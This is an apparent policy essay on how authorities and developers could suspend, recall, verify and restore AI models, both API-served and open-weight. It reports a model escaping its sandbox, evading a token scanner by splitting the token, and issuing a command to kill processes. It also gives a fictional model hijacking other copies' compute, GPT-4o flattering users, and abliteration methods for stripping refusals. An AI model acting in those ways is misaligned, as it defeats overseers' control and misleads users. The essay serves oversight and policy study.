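The most useful safeguard is an expiry date on the suspension. American federal courts set one when they issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the order lasts at most 14 days unless the court extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer period. An AI authority could suspend a model on limited evidence for a similar period, then need stronger evidence to extend the suspension.

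An expiry date also gives the authority a reason to decide quickly, because the suspension lapses unless the authority renews it. Makena's maker could keep selling its drug during a slow hearing, so it had no reason to hurry. A suspended AI developer wants a quick decision, but without an expiry date the authority may not, because it loses little from delay.

The authority should give written reasons with the order, or within a day or two in a real emergency. The reasons should identify the model and version, the finding, the harm officials expect and the narrower measures they considered. They should also say what the developer must do to have the suspension lifted. Written reasons would have helped in June, when officials gave reporters several different accounts of the danger. If some of the evidence is secret, the authority can publish a summary and show the rest to reviewers and company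 lawyers with security clearance.

Somebody other than the official who signed the order should then review it. A panel with its own technical staff could repeat the test and decide, before the order expires, whether to end, narrow or extend it. The panel shouldn't include the developer's competitors or anyone the developer pays. Independent review is also the best protection against political favour, because officials would find it harder to suspend one company's model if a panel could see that a rival's model had the same flaw.

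Compensation is more controversial. It would make officials weigh the costs of a suspension and might make developers more willing to report their own flaws. But if the government had to pay whenever an alarm proved false, it would pay in two out of three cases at the 32% level, and officials might become too cautious to act. A narrower rule could limit payment to cases where the review finds that the authority had no reasonable basis for the order at the time. Another could cover small customers, who did not cause the problem and may have no other income.

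### OpenAI's restoration of a long-running model

The best-documented example of deciding when to restore a model comes from a pause by the developer itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. After OpenAI gave some of its staff access, the model started doing things that the pre-deployment tests hadn't covered.

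In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only on the company's Slack. The task was based on a public benchmark, whose instructions called for posting results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

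In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token to access other systems' private solutions. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. A monitor that checked each step separately could have missed the purpose of the steps.

OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. Engineers then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it had seen no successful serious attempt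 to get around the safeguards.

The company judged everything the monitor missed to be low-severity, but at least one of those judgements seems too lenient. The model had issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out. An authority should rate such a case by what the model tried to do, because a similar attempt might succeed.

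OpenAI also tested its own repair and doesn't report a detection rate. It acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's choices vary and the engineers couldn't recreate each environment perfectly. Such evidence may be enough for limited use by a company's own staff, who are easier to monitor than the public. For a public model, an authority would need outside testers and measured detection rates.

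### Before a model comes back

The developer should first show that the fix solves the original problem without causing too many new ones. The authority needs evidence that restoring the model would cost less than keeping it offline, not proof of perfect safety, which no developer could give. In the earlier example with two positive tests and H at $200 million, a fix whose false alarms cost $1 million a day would justify restoring the model if it removed more than about 88% of the harm.

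Testers then need to try variants of the original attack. A fix that blocks Amazon's prompt may fail if somebody translates it, splits it into steps or hides the request in a longer task. If 300 varied attacks all fail, the testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks of that kind would succeed. But this estimate only covers attacks like the ones they tried, and a real attacker will look for something different. Some of the testers should therefore get time and money to invent new attacks, without being told how the fix works.

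Monitoring has to be ready on the day the model returns, and a named person has to be able to restrict the model again immediately. Otherwise the authority would rely entirely on its tests, which missed the problem once before.

The model should return in stages. It could go first to the developer's own testers, then to vetted customers, then to the public with limits on the length of each run, and finally to everyone on normal terms. The authority should decide in advance how long each stage lasts and what would stop it. A few weeks without a serious incident are limited evidence of safety, because even if such incidents happened once every nine days on average, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in four weeks. If the worst plausible incident is severe, the early stages should last longer or include many more sessions, and the authority should keep checking that the monitor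 can still catch incidents that testers set up.

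## What can a recall achieve for a model served over an API?

A customer's request to an API-served model passes through a gateway, software that checks the customer's key, applies any limits and forwards the request to a machine holding the weights. If the developer removes the model from the gateway's list, every later request for it fails, whichever country it comes from. This is how Anthropic could disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers in less than five hours. A developer can also use the gateway to impose much more limited restrictions.

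### Corrections short of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues sort a developer's options into five groups, which developers can combine to suit the danger. The table gives examples of each and some of their weaknesses.

| What the developer limits | Examples | Useful against | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some customers, or admit only those on a list | A known attacker, or unknown attackers among the general public | People who reach the model through another company's product are hard to identify |
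| Rates | Cap prompts, calls to other software, users or connected applications | Harm that depends on speed or volume, such as mass misinformation | An attacker can split a job among many accounts |
| Features | Filter outputs, stop fine-tuning, shorten the text a model can handle at once | One dangerous ability, such as designing viruses | Shorter limits break applications that send long prompts |
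| Uses | Ban high-stakes uses, offer versions for one narrow task, cut off outside tools | Failures in places such as hospitals | The developer must know what its customers do |
| All access | Remove the model from sale, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | A danger with an unknown cause or no narrower fix | Harmless uses stop too |

Unofficial resellers make limits on users harder to enforce. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 services that sell access to leading models, including in countries where the developers don't offer it. Fifteen belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. A user the developer has blocked could buy access from such a reseller, and the developer would see only the reseller's account. A full shutdown closes this route, because a reseller that only passes requests along has no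 copy of the model.

A list of approved customers lets a developer shut out the public without interrupting service to hospitals. But in one of the fictional cases in *Deployment corrections*, the developer decides to disconnect these customers too, because attackers could probably hack into their accounts.

### From preparation to follow-up

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response to an incident into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. During preparation, the developer decides which events will trigger which measures, who can order those measures and what customers will fall back on. The AI Kill Switch Act would make some technical controls compulsory.

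More than one person should be able to order a shutdown. Toyota let any worker on its production line stop it by pulling a cord, and Amazon's support staff can remove a defective product from sale. Some measures may need to be automatic, because people can be too slow. For example, in 2012 a fault in trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour.

Monitoring combines repeated tests, automatic checks of prompts and answers, and reports from users and the press. If the alarms are too sensitive, staff learn to ignore them, or the system repeatedly shuts down without good reason. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for a shutdown.

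During execution, the developer first contains the harm, for example by blocking a user who is designing a pathogen. It then repairs the model so that nobody else can use it that way. Follow-up includes external tests before the model returns to service, notices to customers, and a review of why the original tests missed the problem.

Another of their fictional cases shows how an automatic shutoff can trigger too late. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of a model's answers have nothing to do with the questions, and the share rises to 30% over the next hour. The developer has set access to shut off automatically when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But people see only about one in ten of the bad answers, because the rest go to software. Even if people marked every bad answer they saw, the marked share would reach 3% only when 30% of all answers were bad, around 3 a.m.

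The automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The company's leaders are asleep, so the team's head follows the written plan and shuts the model down completely. This is the right decision, even though the team is wrong about the cause. The team later discovers that one copy of the model had been replacing customers' requests to other copies with its own, to get more computing power.

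### A shutdown, step by step

In the Heron example, Calder turned off all access in one evening. A real shutdown would involve several tasks, some of which depend on other organisations:

1. **Save the evidence.** Calder stops any automatic deletion of logs and stores a sealed copy of the weights and safeguards. Investigators will need both. Destroying the model may be sensible later, since a stored copy is still worth stealing, but doing it now could make the cause impossible to find.
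2. **Refuse new requests.** The gateway should return a clear error message, so that customers' software can switch to a fallback at once.
3. **End running agents safely.** An agent that is moving a hospital's records might get ten minutes to reach a safe stopping point, while one that is attacking a network must stop immediately. Calder also cancels any passwords and scheduled jobs the agents have created, because these keep working without the model.
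4. **Revoke access at cloud companies.** If a cloud company sells Heron from its own servers, it has to repeat these steps. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write this duty into their contracts and keep a record of every company that hosts the model.
5. **Disable fine-tuned versions.** These may have different names but share the original's flaw, so Calder has to search for every model derived from Heron, whatever its name.
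6. **Reach copies on other people's hardware.** For a copy on a bank's or government agency's closed network, Calder needs a contractual right to demand deletion, and some proof that it has happened.
7. **Decide who inside Calder may still use it.** Engineers have to run Heron to repair it. But OpenAI's long-running model escaped its sandbox when only staff had access, so Calder should limit this work to named people and isolated machines.
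8. **Move customers to an older model.** Calder contacts hospitals and other critical customers first, if possible before it refuses their requests. It also has to check that the older model doesn't have the same flaw.

Under the June order, nationality determined who could use the model internally, regardless of who was needed for the repair or who could do it safely.

### What remains after a shutdown

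A shutdown stops a model from giving new answers but can't retract the ones users already have. If a user has received instructions for a weapon and passed them on, containment has failed. Repairing the model is still worthwhile because it stops other people from getting the same help. The developer's logs may also show who received dangerous answers, and police and security agencies could use those logs to look for the material.

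A developer can't recall stolen weights or rival models already distilled from the model's answers. A developer that detects a theft should therefore tell the authority at once, because switching off the API would take the model away from everyone except the thief.

The flaw may also exist in models that are still running. In the fictional case of the hijacked requests, the developer cancels its planned training runs and refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model could do the same thing. It also asks other companies to keep similarly large models off the internet while researchers design a test. These steps would be expensive, but without them the company might spend weeks removing a danger that customers could still encounter in its previous model or a competitor's.

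### OpenAI's two reversals with GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice reversed a decision about GPT-4o, which was long the default model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans. OpenAI later said its tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

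On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. By then, many people had used the flawed version for three or four days. As with the Airbus A320 software, the update introduced the fault and the earlier version was still available.

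In the other case, which had nothing to do with safety, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Other companies could still use GPT-4o through the API. Some users complained that their work depended on the model, and others that they had grown attached to its manner. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the sudden removal a mistake.

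An authority that suspended a popular model could face the same pressure. People may like a model partly because of the behaviour that makes it harmful, such as flattery, so demand for its return is poor evidence that it is safe. However, users had a fair complaint about the lack of notice, since OpenAI faced no emergency.

### Customers who depend on one model

The June shutdown led one customer, Legion LegalTech, to sue, and allied governments lost a security tool. Suspending a well-established model would probably do more harm, because few businesses could have built much around Fable 5 in three days and Anthropic's older models kept running. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that Microsoft withdrew Tay and Meta withdrew Galactica before other products came to depend on them. They worry that companies will become less willing to pull a model as more customers build on it.

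A customer can reduce this risk by testing a fallback before it needs one. The fallback could be an older model, another company's model, ordinary software or human staff. It should be unlikely to go offline for the same reason as the main model. A company that used Fable 5 and kept Mythos 5 in reserve would have lost both in June, because they were the same underlying model. A fallback from another developer avoids that problem, but the customer has to check that its own prompts and software work with both models.

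Some jobs have no adequate fallback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that for the most dangerous uses, such as nuclear launch decisions, it may be better to limit the AI's role from the start than to rely on a backup.

A developer that plans to retire an old model can give customers months of notice so they can move, much as Joseph Califano gave doctors 90 days to move patients off phenformin. In an emergency, customers may get no notice, so the fallback has to be ready beforehand. A sensible rule would require long notice for ordinary retirements and tested fallbacks for critical services, without letting either requirement delay an urgent suspension.

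Contracts can also discourage a developer from taking a model offline. A guarantee of 99.9% availability allows only about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A developer facing large penalties after the first hour would have a reason to restore a dangerous model too soon. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies, and refunds or credits that depend on the type of customer. They also mention insurance pools, in which developers would share the losses when one of them had to withdraw a model. A pool would need rules to prevent developers from being careless at the other members' expense.

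### Checking that a model is really off

The simplest check is to send the suspended model a request and see whether it fails. This would catch a developer that openly ignored the order, but not one that kept serving the model under another name or only to a few customers.

Inspectors can also ask for the gateway's settings, a list of the weights loaded on each machine, and the logs of requests and payments. The developer controls most of these records, so inspectors need something to compare them with. Cloud companies charge by the amount of computing used, and inspectors could use their bills to find machines missing from the developer's list. This works less well for developers that own their data centres. A bill also can't show which model a machine was running, only that the machine was busy.

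### Statistical tests of which model is answering

Outsiders can learn something about which model an API is serving from its answers alone. Researchers developed methods for this mainly to catch companies that sell access to one model and secretly deliver a cheaper one. Asking a model for its name is no use, because it may be following a hidden instruction to give a different one.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a better approach, in which the tester sends the same prompts to the suspect API and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the answers position by position. If answers from the two sources differ more from each other than answers from the same source do, the models are probably different. The tester shuffles the two sets together many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

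With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test caught a typical alteration, such as compressing the model to save money, 77.4% of the time. It caught every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, where its success rate was about 75%. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services in the study all passed. The paper discloses the connection and says the company didn't see the results before publication.

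Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested newer models with even simpler questions, asking them to pick from a list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model tends to pick different options, so 50 answers to each of five questions can be used to identify it. For the four models examined most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost at most five cents.

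That accuracy figure is a poor guide to false alarms, however, because it is an average over 16 cases, only one of which involves an honest service. Even if the test wrongly flagged the honest service 5% of the time, the average would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. At that rate, an authority that checked 200 honest services would get about ten false alarms. Repeating the test would remove most of those that arose by chance.

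Some false alarms have a lasting cause, though. Customers and resellers often change a model's settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. These changes can make the model look like a different one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often its audit raised an alarm after various changes.

| What changed | Audits that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
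| Slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 30% |
| Temperature set to zero | 60% |
| Different reasoning effort | 61% |
| A different model | 78% |

A change in reasoning effort therefore set off the alarm almost as often as a real swap. The audit's estimate of the share of answers that came from another model made it easier to tell the two apart, averaging 53% after a real swap and 14% after a change in reasoning effort.

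A dishonest company can also send only some requests to a substitute model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that Gao's test did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from a compressed version of the same model. A company could also recognise the tester's questions and send only those to the right model. Miao and colleagues can estimate the share of traffic sent to a substitute, but in their simulations the estimate was still typically off by up to two percentage points after 2,500 requests. A company that used a suspended model for 1% of requests could easily escape notice.

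### Using the tests after a recall

After a suspension, the authority should worry if an API's answers match those of the suspended model, which the provider might still be serving under an older model's name. Customers normally have the opposite worry, that the answers don't match the model they paid for.

To make this comparison, the authority needs the suspended model's fingerprint, which nobody can collect through the API once the model is off. The authority should collect one when it approves the model and after every update. For the four models that Miao and colleagues priced, a reference fingerprint took 5,000 requests and cost less than a dollar. If the authority failed to do so, it could still make one from the preserved weights.

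A match would be strong evidence that the developer had broken the order, because different models rarely gave matching answers. A mismatch would be much weaker evidence of compliance, because in the same experiments hidden instructions about the style or format of answers were often enough to make a model fail to match its own fingerprint. A developer could use such an instruction to disguise the suspended model, or fine-tune the model slightly, which would change the fingerprint but might leave the dangerous ability intact. The authority should therefore also test the replacement for the original danger.

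A reseller that still advertises a suspended model may be selling a different model under that name. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 services from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. But the authority can't dismiss the reseller's claim without a test, because the reseller might have a stolen copy. A single test that doesn't find the suspended model isn't conclusive, since a reseller can change models at any time.

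Secure hardware could provide stronger evidence. Some new AI chips can run a model in a protected area and produce a signed statement of which software and weights are inside. When Cai and colleagues tried this with a small model, total output fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but by about 15% with a single request. Developers would have to adopt the system, and the authority would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A signed statement can show that one machine is running an approved model, but the authority still needs inspectors and a complete list of the developer's machines to rule out another machine running the suspended model.

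## What can a recall achieve once a model's weights are public?

The checks on an API-served model depend on finding the machines its developer owns or rents, but copies of published weights can be on anyone's computer, online or offline. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for such models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards, control access or withdraw the model.

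An authority can still give orders to some of the people who distribute and use the model. Those orders may work quite well against accidental harm, since a hospital that learns its model recommends wrong doses will want to stop using it. The orders do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because criminals have no reason to comply.

### Why nobody can call the copies back

Filters and monitoring run on a developer's servers, so a downloaded model's only safeguard is usually its trained refusals, which users can remove. One method, called abliteration, is to find the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing a request and suppress it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) explains that this took technical knowledge until late 2025, when a free program called Heretic reduced it to one command. People published about 89 new "uncensored" models a month on Hugging Face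 in the 22 months before Heretic came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards.

This treatment is hardly necessary for some open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers repeated the request until it complied. CAISI found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did not stop it from helping to develop attacks on software.

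Hardware limits who can run the biggest models at home. Users often compress a model to about four bits, or half a byte, per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters and needs about 160 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card holds. Most people therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which may fall under an authority's jurisdiction. This limit doesn't last long, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier's performance within a year.

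### Takedowns and the copies that survived

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher used Hugging Face to publish GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the message board 4chan. It produced toxic posts, and Hugging Face took it down. By then, more than 1,000 users had downloaded it, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*.

The model's page already had checksums for people who downloaded the files from other users' computers by torrent. A checksum is a short code that shows whether a copy is identical to the original. In *Conditions for availability*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one participant asked whether he could add a link to another source. Another thought not, since that would defeat the purpose of the block. But other websites had no such rule. *GPT-4chan*, a help page for text-generation-webui, a program that runs models, said that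 Hugging Face had shut the model down, and it linked to torrents and direct downloads. A copy of that page from October 2024 still had the links.

The takedown also didn't stop people from making something similar. By 2025 a user called v2ray had trained a new model on 4chan data and published it on Hugging Face as GPT4chan-8B.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had many more users. Stanford researcher David Thiel had found child abuse images in LAION, a dataset used to train image generators, and he wanted "tainted models" withdrawn as well. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. It called this a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

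The next day, a Hugging Face user said that copies already saved on people's computers should still work. The removal had broken some software that fetched files from Runway's page, but users could point it to a copy elsewhere. When someone later asked on Hugging Face's forum how to get the model, they were directed to another page with the same content. One user uploaded an archive copy that was still available in 2026, and the hosting company DeepInfra was still listing the model a year after the removal.

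Runway's removal was a weak test of what an authority could do, because Runway took down its own page without asking anyone to delete other copies. Hugging Face might have removed the other pages if a government had ordered it to. Stability AI had earlier asked Hugging Face to remove the same model, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face flagged the page and waited for a formal legal request, and Stability AI then withdrew its complaint. But even removing every copy from Hugging Face would have left the copies on people's own machines.

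Advance notice can make a takedown less effective. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the image-model sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave uploaders a short period before removing the files. 404 Media reports that users organised on the chat service Discord to download the models and upload about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. An authority that wants a model removed should therefore contact all the major hubs privately and announce the order only after they have acted, rather than give the long notice that suits the retirement of a harmless model.

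### How many copies there are

10a Labs counted uncensored language models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed versions, or about 2.4 per original. Other users had made roughly 1,800 compressed versions of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model. If Hugging Face deleted that producer's account, those versions would remain.

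These figures have some weaknesses. An AI model sorted the pages without human checks, and the count covers pages rather than distinct sets of weights. 10a Labs also relies on how widely people had shared copies to infer that they survive a takedown. After 10a Labs collected its data, the Hugging Face pages of one large distributor, Triangle104, disappeared along with 936 compressed versions. 10a Labs says downstream copies persist but doesn't say how many of the 936 are still available elsewhere.

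The same data suggest that an order might have the most effect if it targeted Ollama and the three accounts that made 52% of the compressed versions. Ollama lets people install a model with a single command. Of 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found using uncensored models, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. If an authority got a dangerous model removed from Ollama and those three accounts, casual users would find it harder to run, but skilled users could still compress the original themselves.

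### What an order could still do

An authority has several measures to choose from, and each affects different people.

| Measure | Whom it stops | Whom it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the model from hubs | People looking for it casually, and software that downloads it automatically | Anyone with a saved copy, a torrent or access to another site |
| End the licence | Companies that obey licence terms | Criminals, and possibly users whose licence has no clause for ending it |
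| Bar cloud and hosting companies from running it | Customers without suitable hardware | People with their own hardware or a host outside the authority's reach |
| Forbid commercial use | Businesses that fear fines or lawsuits | Private users and criminals |
| Notify known users | Careful users who hadn't heard about the danger | Users nobody can identify, and people who want the dangerous ability |

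A hosting ban is probably the strongest of these measures for a large model. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American service providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. An order to those providers would stop Airbnb from using a model without anyone inspecting its computers. It would also affect criminals who rent computing power, unless they disguised the model or rented abroad. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly concludes that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

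Ending a licence may have no legal effect on existing users. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute the files and has no clause for ending that permission. Even if Z.ai stopped offering the model, people with copies could argue that they are still allowed to use and share them. A legal ban on commercial use avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the developer's licence.

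To send notices, an authority needs to know who has the model. Some hubs require users to log in and accept a licence before downloading certain models, which produces a list of accounts. But the list omits everyone who got the files from somewhere else. The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make American companies publish their use of Chinese models. The rule is meant to discourage reliance on those models, but an authority could also use the disclosures to identify businesses to warn about a dangerous flaw.

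A provider that received an EU recall request under Article 93 couldn't withdraw copies that other people had already downloaded, but it could take down its own download page, warn users and publish a repaired version. Careful users would probably switch to the repaired version, but an attacker could keep the old one.

### Protections built in before release

Because a recall can do so little, some researchers try to make open models harder to misuse. Developers have to apply these methods before publishing the weights, so the methods reduce the need for a recall but can't replace one.

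One approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on harmful material and adjusts the weights to make that fine-tuning fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Qi and colleagues then showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat such safeguards. A real attacker can choose attacks that the training did not prepare the model for.

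Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, while keeping their abilities in other subjects. Earlier methods had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

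An attacker could afford more fine-tuning. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token by a common rule of thumb, so fine-tuning this model on 300 million tokens would take roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about nine hours on one H100 chip. Finding enough good text on a specialised subject may be harder than paying for the computing. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection when a model can search the web.

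Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out, because programmers need much of it to find and fix flaws. But developers have begun to weaken their models' hacking ability before release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent did this with Hy4 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The key test will be how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the ability. Alibaba avoided this problem by keeping the weights of its latest flagship model private.

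### Reducing the danger outside the model

If an authority can't remove a dangerous model, it can try to make the model less useful to attackers. Such measures also help against stolen weights and rival models with the same ability.

The most direct measure against hacking is to fix vulnerable software. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them severe. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic. Once users install a fix, a model can't exploit that flaw against them.

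A security fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox security fixes that Anthropic gave it, and from 8 of 21 fixes for the core of Windows, for which it didn't have the source code. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can appear there before users get the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and getting it onto people's computers.

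Warning likely targets can help before a fix is ready. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August because the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During its security reviews, the company alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems. Two weeks is enough time to disconnect an exposed server or apply an existing fix, but may be far too short for a hospital that has to replace old equipment.

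For biology, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. These checks work whether or not the customer used an AI model. Their main weakness is that a customer can go to a supplier that doesn't screen, so an authority would have to include every supplier it can reach. Screening also doesn't prevent the use of weapons that don't require custom DNA.

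### How open models limit the recall of closed ones

An authority can switch off a model served through an API, but people may soon be able to download an open model that is just as capable. Several groups have measured how long open models take to match closed ones.

| Published | Tester | Ability measured | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
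| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

In May, Epoch AI put the gap in general ability at 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it uses fewer tests. In 2025, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

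The gap also depends on the model and the skill. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind overall but only four in hacking. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which outperformed GLM-5.2, was still far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their abilities. But it also warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

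The lag starts when the closed model comes out, so part of it may already have passed by the time of a recall:

*time gained = lag − age of the closed model when it goes offline*

If open models lag by four to seven months, withdrawing a three-month-old model gains one to four months. Fable 5 was only three days old when it was recalled in June. If the government had kept it offline permanently, open models might have caught up in hacking between October 2026 and January 2027, or later if the April jumps prove hard to copy. If Anthropic is right that an open model could already reproduce the specific behaviour in Amazon's report, the recall gained no time for that behaviour.

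A few months can still help if people use them to repair software and warn targets. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. A complete shutdown also takes the model away from those defenders, which is a reason to restore access for selected organisations first, as the government did with Mythos 5.

A recall can also send customers to open models with weaker safeguards. Kitson's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the June restrictions might help Chinese developers. Open models can also attract users by costing less. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who found hackers on Russian-language forums discussing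 how easy GLM-5.2 is to jailbreak.

The lag could grow if developers publish fewer of their best models. In October, China proposed export controls on advanced AI technology, including large models that meet certain thresholds. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), these include 10²⁶ operations of training compute, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten. The controls would not cover use over an API. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that what counts as an export is less clear for an AI model than for a physical product. If the final rules cover published weights, recalling a closed model could gain more time than it would today.

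### The dispute over stricter evidence

Some people conclude that publishing a model's weights should require much stronger evidence of safety than offering the model through an API. O'Brien and colleagues advise frontier developers to keep control over access to their models. AISI describes releasing the weights of a highly capable hacking model as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", but it doesn't call for a ban.

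A rough calculation shows why permanence matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has an unknown danger that would cause $10 million of harm a day. If an authority found the danger and suspended the model after 30 days, the expected harm would be 0.05 × $10 million × 30, or $15 million. If the weights were public and the danger lasted two years, until better defences made the model harmless, the expected harm would be $365 million. To bring this down to $15 million, testers would have to reduce the 5% chance to about 0.2%.

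Supporters of open models answer that only the extra harm should count. If criminals can already download something nearly as good, one more model may add very little, as OpenAI concluded about gpt-oss. In the example, if existing open models would cause 95% of the same harm anyway, the expected extra harm over two years falls to about $18 million. But if each developer compares its model only with the last open release, each new model may look safe while the total danger grows large. An authority could reduce this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed older one.

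Open weights also help outsiders check developers' claims. AISI points out that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. Researchers can keep an open model unchanged for years and measure how much new tools improve it, which is the figure needed to set a re-test schedule. With a closed model, they depend on the developer to keep the old version available.

Some users benefit from the fact that open models can't be recalled. AISI lists this as one of the benefits of open models, since providers can't change them or take them away. A hospital that ran an open model on its own computers in June didn't have to worry about a Commerce Department letter to another company. Users are protected from a mistaken or political shutdown, but they will also keep using a faulty model if nobody tells them about the fault.

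Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights and how a ban would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. A milder option would be to delay the release of weights, as Z.ai did for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic set for their most capable hacking models.

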